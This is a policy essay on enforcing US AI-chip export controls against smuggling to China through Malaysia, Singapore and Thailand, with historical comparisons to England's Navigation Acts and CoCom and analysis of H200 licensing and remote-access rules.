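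Singapore relies on its ordinary criminal law. Its Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) that the government investigates only breaches of Singapore's own laws, but does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round another country's controls.

However, lying to a supplier can break Singapore's own laws. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes a case against executives of the Aperia group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three of them allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that Aperia companies would be the end users of the servers they were buying. A fourth person, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years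 in prison, the same maximum as the American export-control charge in the Supermicro case. Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

Malay Mail (2025) put the value of the case at about US$390 million, and ThePrint reports that the servers went on to Malaysia. As of July 2026 the accusations had not led to convictions. If prosecutors win, a false promise to an American supplier will be a serious crime in Singapore, even though the American rule behind the promise has no force there. A buyer who decided to sell to China a year after ordering the servers would be harder to convict, because he would not have lied when he bought them.

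Thailand is more exposed, according to *The US-China AI Chip War*, a Fulcrum commentary on Southeast Asia's response. In May 2026 American authorities publicly linked a Bangkok company to the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme, so prosecuting it could embarrass the government. Fulcrum argues that many governments in the region are limited more by their ability to enforce controls than by their willingness. To find out whether a data centre's customer is Chinese, a regulator may have to trace its owners through holding companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, and a merger can change who those owners are.

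Even a government willing to help needs to know who bought the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that his officials could not enforce the new American rules without knowing who imported the chips, and that he had asked Washington for a list (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country had asked the United States for information in the Megaspeed investigation, but "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

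American investigators may have had good reasons to keep evidence to themselves, such as the risk that it would reach the suspects. But as a result, the United States holds many of the sales records, while Singapore and Malaysia have the power to search warehouses in their territory. Malaysia could fill part of the gap itself by requiring licences to import AI chips and making data centres disclose who uses them. It does neither, as Teoh (2026) points out in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

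### American chips and Chinese customers

Malaysia has a lot to lose by offending either the United States or China. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved about 60 billion ringgit ($15 billion) of investment from the United States and about 38 billion ringgit ($9 billion) each from China and Singapore (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Data centres and cloud computing made up over a third of all approved investment.

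Many of Malaysia's Chinese customers come because its data centres can lawfully run Nvidia chips. If Malaysia lost the chips, it would lose much of the Chinese business too, so these figures don't show that it must choose between American suppliers and Chinese customers. This gives the United States leverage over Malaysia that Parliament never had over Amsterdam, whose merchants did not need English permission to sell German linen or Swedish iron.

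This helps explain how quickly Malaysia changed course on Megaspeed. On 10 November 2026, Johari said that the company's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because nobody had produced credible evidence or made a formal request. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix by 19 November. After Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November, Malaysia told data-centre operators not to host or serve any of them.

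Banks reacted even faster than ministers. Before the United States published its new rule, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Amsterdam credit helped merchants evade the Navigation Acts in the eighteenth century, but lenders to Malaysian data centres have a reason to avoid borrowers who might be evading the chip controls, because a data centre that cannot get chips may not be able to repay its loan.

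Singapore depends less on Chinese demand for local computing. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips ended up in use there. Most of the rest were recorded as sales to Singapore but went straight to other countries. Singapore has a larger interest in protecting its reputation as a safe place to do business, which a smuggling scandal would damage. Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents in June 2025, and Lawrence Wong has offered to help with further checks. He told reporters that he wants a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement".

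American pressure works best while Washington still has something to withhold. The November rule also restricts data centres that serve large Chinese users, so it threatens the business that gave Malaysia a reason to cooperate. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity that Southeast Asian operators had signed contracts for "may not happen". A government that expects to lose its Chinese customers even if it cooperates has less reason to search cargoes for BIS.

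So far, Malaysia has complied while bargaining over the terms. On 1 December its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese companies from making chips there for their own market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him on chips made in Malaysia, so it is unclear what he would accept for imported Nvidia processors. Five days later he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers. He was seeking a common position within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and had begun talks with Singapore on a joint response, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

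### From the Diffusion Rule to the five-country rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to deal with all third countries through a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Nearly all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

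Each country in this middle tier could import chips equivalent to 49,901 H100s in total through 2027, unless its companies met strict security conditions and won approval for more. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the aim was to leave fewer spare chips that could be diverted to China. Officials can enforce a cap without having to detect a buyer's lies. Epoch AI puts the servers in the Supermicro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times a middle-tier country's whole allocation. If the cap had applied in 2024, Company-1 could not have used false leases to buy so many.

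The rule had a gap for small orders, though. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. Thirty shell companies buying 1,699 each would have obtained almost 51,000, more than the cap. They would have had to notify BIS, but BIS would again have had to work out which buyers were genuine.

A cap also restricts honest buyers. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, because developers there planned to expand data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. It warned that middle-tier countries might work together to build AI systems that depended less on the United States. Industry and foreign partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

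Since 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China had needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was therefore unclear whether the older requirement still applied to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. The uncertainty lasted until 31 May 2026, when BIS published guidance that the requirement did apply, Quartz (2026) reports.

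BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and replaced it with a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Commerce Department says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report any sale they make under the exemption, Morrison Foerster notes. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep buying chips while a Malaysian company there has to wait for approval.

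The exemption has a practical justification, because BIS can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, much as Parliament's restrictions on foreign ships did for English shipowners. But it gives smugglers a reason to pass themselves off as American, a modern form of "colouring", so how well the exemption works depends on how much BIS knows about who owns the buyer.

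Parliament and BIS both widened their rules after traders found, or seemed likely to find, a way round the earlier ones:

| Gap in the earlier rule | Response | Time since the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colonists shipped produce through Ireland | Parliament removed Ireland from the bonds, 1671 | 11 years |
| Colonists sent produce to another colony, then to Europe | Parliament imposed a duty at loading, 1673 | 13 years |
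| Shippers claimed that paying the duty freed them to go anywhere | Parliament required a bond as well, 1696 | 36 years |
| Sellers could send chips to China through Macau | BIS added Macau, January 2023 | 3 months |
| Chinese companies could buy through foreign subsidiaries | BIS required licences based on the parent's headquarters, October 2023 | 1 year |
| Buyers in Southeast Asia sent chips on to China | BIS required licences for five countries, November 2026 | 4 years |

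BIS has updated its rules much faster than Parliament did, and it expected to make frequent changes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, on the October 2023 changes, cited press reports that more would follow at least once a year. But BIS is now closing gaps in other countries' economies, and their governments can negotiate, retaliate or stop helping. Parliament mostly closed gaps inside its own empire, where colonists could complain but had no seat in the House of Commons and no foreign policy.

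### What CoCom adds

From 1949 to 1994, the United States worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom is a closer precedent than the Navigation Acts in one important way, because its purpose was to hold back a rival's military technology. The fullest comparison with today's controls on China is *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study that is pessimistic about both.

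According to the study, CoCom's lists kept growing because civilian and military technology were hard to separate, American officials used the controls for wider foreign-policy purposes, and politicians at home competed to look tough. By the late 1970s the Defense Department wanted to restrict the know-how for making advanced products as well as the products themselves. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to depart from the shared controls.

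Domestic politics also affected the November 2026 rule. BIS issued it during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down". The Navigation Acts are a weaker parallel here because, although Parliament added enforcement powers in 1696, the core list of enumerated goods had changed little since 1660.

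CoCom's best-known failure involved companies from two of its own member countries. American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced the improvement to milling machines sold by Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg. Even a government that has agreed to a control may not make its own companies comply, and Malaysia and Singapore have not agreed to the American chip list.

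A smuggled AI chip does less lasting damage than a smuggled milling machine, though. The Soviet navy could use one machine to make many propellers, whereas a chip adds only its own computing power, and its owner learns very little from it about how to make another. The propeller case is therefore a better guide to controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

CoCom's effect is hard to judge. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, a historian of Soviet technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. A delay of two to five years would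 matter a great deal in AI, where a leading chip goes out of date in about that time.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that controls on China will work less well than those on the Soviet Union did, because Chinese companies are much better at using and improving foreign technology than Soviet ones were, and because America's partners trade far more with China. The first point is persuasive for factories and equipment, but less so for finished chips, since a Soviet laboratory would also have gained from a powerful computer it could not copy. The second fits Anwar's search for a common ASEAN position. The paper also predicts that cooperation will weaken over time, but in November 2026 Malaysia was doing more to enforce American controls than it had eighteen months earlier, perhaps because the pressure was still new.

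### Whether the trade moves on

If smugglers can switch to another country, each new licence requirement will annoy one more government for little gain. The cases so far show that smugglers use several countries at once, but not that they move on whenever one tightens its rules. The servers in Singapore's fraud case went to Malaysia before Malaysia had a permit rule, so the rule cannot be why they went there. Americans raised the alarm about the Bangkok company ten months after Malaysia introduced its permits, which looks as if smugglers moved in response, but the alleged sales could have begun long before the permits. Smugglers were still using Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, fifteen months after the permit rule began.

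The five-country rule is too recent for customs data to show its effect. In 2027, researchers could check whether server imports rose suddenly in countries outside the rule, and compare any rise with the electricity that data centres there can supply to servers. If imports grew much faster than the power to run them, smuggling would be the most likely explanation. C4ADS traced some restricted processors through India, which is not one of the five countries.

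A large scheme needs a host country where its orders look normal, which limits where it can move. Company-1's chips would have needed about 56 megawatts. Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, so such a buyer would account for about a quarter of one per cent of that demand. In a country with only 200 megawatts of data centres, the same buyer would need more than a quarter of the total, and a licensing officer or salesman should notice. Eighteenth-century merchants had more choice. Sugar smugglers already used both Dutch and Danish islands, and they could have used any other island with a harbour and a tolerant governor.

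Smugglers also lose time when they move to a new country. Suppose they need six months to set up companies and find suppliers there. If BIS takes four years to restrict each country, they lose six months out of every 54, or about 11 per cent of their working time. If BIS takes one year, they lose a third. Small traders, who might need only a freight agent and a false label, would lose much less.

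The Diffusion Rule would have closed off most of these alternatives in advance, but the government dropped it after only four months. Even that rule left the eighteen allies open to diversion, including Japan, where prosecutors say Liaw wanted a stand-in buyer for Megaspeed.

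## Legal routes to the same goods

Smugglers earn the most when their customers have no legal alternative. Under the Navigation Acts, Dutch merchants could legally buy as much Virginia tobacco as they liked once it had landed in England. Chinese companies can legally use advanced American chips either by buying certain models under a US licence or by renting computing time on chips in another country.

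### Tobacco and rice through Britain

Merchants in London and Glasgow lawfully sent large amounts of colonial produce to Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Holland had long been a major market for re-exported tobacco, and according to Morgan it was the most important one from 1771 to 1792.

The law required rice shipped from South Carolina and Georgia to Holland to stop in Britain on the way. British people ate little rice, so most of what arrived went on to Holland and Germany. British re-exports of rice to Holland trebled between 1760–1763 and 1772–1774.

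A Rotterdam dealer who bought tobacco in London could inspect it, insure the cargo openly and sue a dishonest seller. A smuggler had to undercut the London price by enough to make up for the loss of these advantages.

### What a refund did to the smuggler's margin

Britain had a refund on re-exported goods, called the drawback. Without it, import duties would have made the lawful route through Britain expensive. With it, a smuggler who sailed straight to Rotterdam saved only the cost of the detour, the British merchants' commission and any duty the government kept.

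The table uses 1767 tea prices to show how much difference a refund could make, although this tea went from London to America rather than to Holland. That year, Parliament began refunding the British duty on tea sent to the colonies and charged a smaller colonial duty instead.

| Pence per pound of bohea | With full British tax | With the refund and colonial duty |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful price | 53 | 28 |
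| Amsterdam price | 22 | 22 |
| Smuggler's margin | 31 | 6 |
| Share of tea he could lose and still break even | 58% | 21% |

The last row is based on the smuggler selling at the lawful price, and it excludes freight, bribes and the value of any ship he lost. One hundred pounds of tea cost him 2,200 pence in Amsterdam. To recover that, he had to sell 42 pounds at 53 pence a pound, or 79 pounds at 28 pence. If officers seized a quarter of his tea, he still made a good profit at the higher price but lost money at the lower one.

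The refund therefore made modest enforcement more useful, but smuggling continued because colonial officers probably seized far less than a fifth of the tea. Refunds also led to fraud, as in the tea trade with Ireland.

### The terms for H200 chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

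BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. The exporter also has to show that:

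- an independent American laboratory has tested samples in the United States;
- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States;
- the sale will not delay American customers' orders;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips secure;
- no military, weapons or military-intelligence user will get them.

This policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shenzhen has to go to the United States for testing and then back across the Pacific. When it enters the United States, the importer owes a 25 per cent tariff, from which nearly all chips for American use are exempt. Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, argues that the policy and the tariff together work much like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.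 He considers it unclear whether officials intended this effect.

The detour makes the H200 policy much more like the enumeration rule than the original chip controls were. Both send goods through the controlling country on their way to a foreign buyer:

| | Virginia tobacco for Amsterdam | H200 chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory stop | A British port | The United States, for testing |
| Tax on the way | Import duty, with a refund on re-export | 25% tariff, with no refund |
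| Limit on quantity | None | Half of shipments to American users |
| Limit on the final user | None in peacetime | No military users |

The presidential proclamation that created the tariff expressly bars drawback. Parliament gave up revenue so that lawful merchants could compete for Dutch customers. Washington keeps the tax, which leaves smugglers a larger margin. If a chip costs $25,000 before the tariff and the Chinese buyer bears the whole tax, he pays $31,250. A smuggler who can get the same chip for $25,000 then has up to $6,250 to cover his costs and profit. With a full refund, the smuggler would have no margin unless he could find cheaper chips.

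Companies may be able to avoid the tariff. Pillsbury points out that American customs law lets importers bring in goods for testing without paying duty, if they post a bond and re-export the goods within a set time. If H200s qualify, the government could collect much less than Trump promised.

### Licensed chips in Hong Kong

The Commerce Department approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. These figures, which cover approvals rather than deliveries, come from data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

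A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments of the chips to the mainland. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 chips, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each received only about 10,000 by August.

The main obstacle was China's own government, which wanted companies to keep the H200s outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would face less competition at home. American rules made it easier to ship the chips to China than to a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia, for which BIS still presumed that it would refuse a licence. Hong Kong suited both governments because it counts as part of China under US export rules but has its own customs border. Chinese regulators told companies that they could send the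 chips there.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

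Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November, announced that month that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. The $2.4 billion in chip sales was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have been about $600 million, roughly eleven times BIS's recent annual spending on export enforcement.

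Dutch officials had no comparable reason to keep Virginia tobacco out of Amsterdam, because the city's merchants profited from handling it and Dutch farmers could not have replaced the whole supply. China, however, wants to protect its own chipmakers. Legal chip sales therefore need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments, but smugglers can still find customers when only one agrees.

Prices in China suggest that licensed sales had not met demand. In late October, a mainland seller quoted about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). This was only an asking price, but a university procurement notice that month listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each, about twice the price of a licensed chip in the example above.

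### Renting chips abroad

Nobody in Amsterdam could smoke tobacco that stayed in a London warehouse, so remote access has no counterpart in the colonial trade. A Chinese company that wants to train an AI model on chips in Malaysia can do it in four steps:

1. It rents computing time from a data-centre operator, directly or through an intermediary.
2. Its engineers send their code and training data to the data centre over the internet.
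3. The chips carry out the training.
4. The engineers download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can then run the model in China.

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, the chips never leave the country, and the company keeps the model after the rental ends. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) mentions a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an arrangement in Indonesia. Renting can therefore give a Chinese company better chips than the H200s it is allowed to buy.

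The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access separately in November, in the same rule that introduced licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The agency explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

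The rule regulates the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster explains that anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have their ultimate parent there. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers a later change of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and then starts renting them to a Chinese company, it may need a licence even though the chips have not moved.

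BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold, as would roughly 300 of the newer B200s. The H100s would draw about half a megawatt before cooling, while industry estimates suggest that about 700 megawatts of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The rule should therefore reach almost any large data centre with important Chinese customers.

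A company can do useful work below the limit, such as adapting an existing model or running one for its own customers, but it could not train one of today's leading models on 760 H100s in a reasonable time. The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so an operator that rented 400 H100s to each of two Chinese companies would exceed it.

BIS also adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers would exceed the limit, but two independent sites would not. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in all. That could suit many separate experiments, but a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. Linking the sites for such a run would bring them under the rule.

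Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or BIS may restrict their future supplies. Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. But an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply, whatever a court might decide about those rentals.

### Revenue and denial

Parliament could welcome Dutch customers who bought tobacco through London, because their purchases employed English ships and earned English merchants a commission. Each customer who switched from a smuggler to the lawful trade brought England more of this business. Parliament did not mind that the Dutch ended up with plenty of tobacco.

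BIS imposed the original chip controls to limit China's computing capacity, and a licensed chip adds as much to that capacity as a smuggled one of the same kind. Replacing every smuggled chip with a lawfully sold one would solve the problem for a government that wanted revenue, but would do very little for one that wanted to limit China's capacity.

The H200 policy made revenue an aim alongside denial. Esposito and Sergi report that Trump described the United States as "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value". Under a 25 per cent tariff, the Treasury earns more when China buys more, so it has an interest in sales that BIS might have good reason to refuse.

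Washington's policies on chip sales and rentals are also hard to reconcile. In the first half of 2026 the Commerce Department let Tencent buy 150,000 chips for use in China, but since November suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips for it to rent in Malaysia if the data centre exceeds the equivalent of 760 H100s. If the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, there is a case for being stricter about sales than rentals, because the United States can press a Malaysian operator to cut off a customer but cannot recover an H200 from a data centre in Shenzhen. The argument for restricting rentals is that they give customers access to newer chips and let them keep any model they train. Limited rentals of older chips would avoid much of that problem, but BIS's threshold is based on computing power, regardless of chip generation.

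### Whether licensed sales undercut smuggling

Licensed chips can undercut smuggled ones on price. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 include brokered sales at around $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,250 for the licensed chip in the example above. A smuggler would have to cut his price by more than a third to compete, and few companies would risk buying a server without a warranty to save a little money. Demand for smuggled chips also appeared to fall in July 2025, when the United States let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 again.

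Licences give BIS information too. An exporter has to name the buyer and describe how it will keep the chips secure, whereas a smuggler hides both. Licensing also lets the government choose which technology to allow for export. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports the Trump administration's argument that the H200 is generations behind the latest chips. That argument has become more persuasive because Nvidia has since begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which puts the H200 two generations behind.

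Licensed sales might also weaken China's chip industry by taking customers from it. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200s is evidence that Chinese officials take this possibility seriously.

Opponents object that the lower price of licensed chips lets Chinese companies buy more computing power. A company with $10 million could get 200 H100-equivalents from a smuggler at $50,000 each, or 320 H200s under licence at $31,250. It would stop buying from the smuggler and have 60 per cent more computing power.

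The 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved in six months have more computing capacity than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, which was 660,000 H100-equivalents. Even if licensed sales on that scale had ended all smuggling, China would probably have gained more computing capacity than it lost.

According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely". The January rule falls well short of that, because it limits quantity and requires a licence. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress more specifically that H200s would help China's armed forces with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous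 drones.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received permission to buy 272,000 chips between them, about 31 per cent of the approved total. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military ties. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. He described the chips as already shipped, though the committee's data show only approvals. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't prove that a company would use these chips for military work, but American officials have little power to check once the chips are in China.

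Licensed sales would not remove all of the smugglers' customers either. A weapons laboratory could not get a licence, and a company that wanted Blackwell chips could not lawfully import them to China. Smugglers might lose the large commercial market for older chips and still supply these buyers. Chips would be harder for them to get if the smugglers depended on commercial orders to cover their costs, but easier if licensed companies quietly resold a few of their H200s inside China.

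The events of 2026 were a poor test because Beijing held back most of the licensed chips. The restrictions on remote access may be a better one. Chinese companies that lose rented capacity in February 2027 will need another source of computing, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to them. If smugglers fill part of the gap, black-market prices should rise first, as buyers who used to rent start competing for the same servers.
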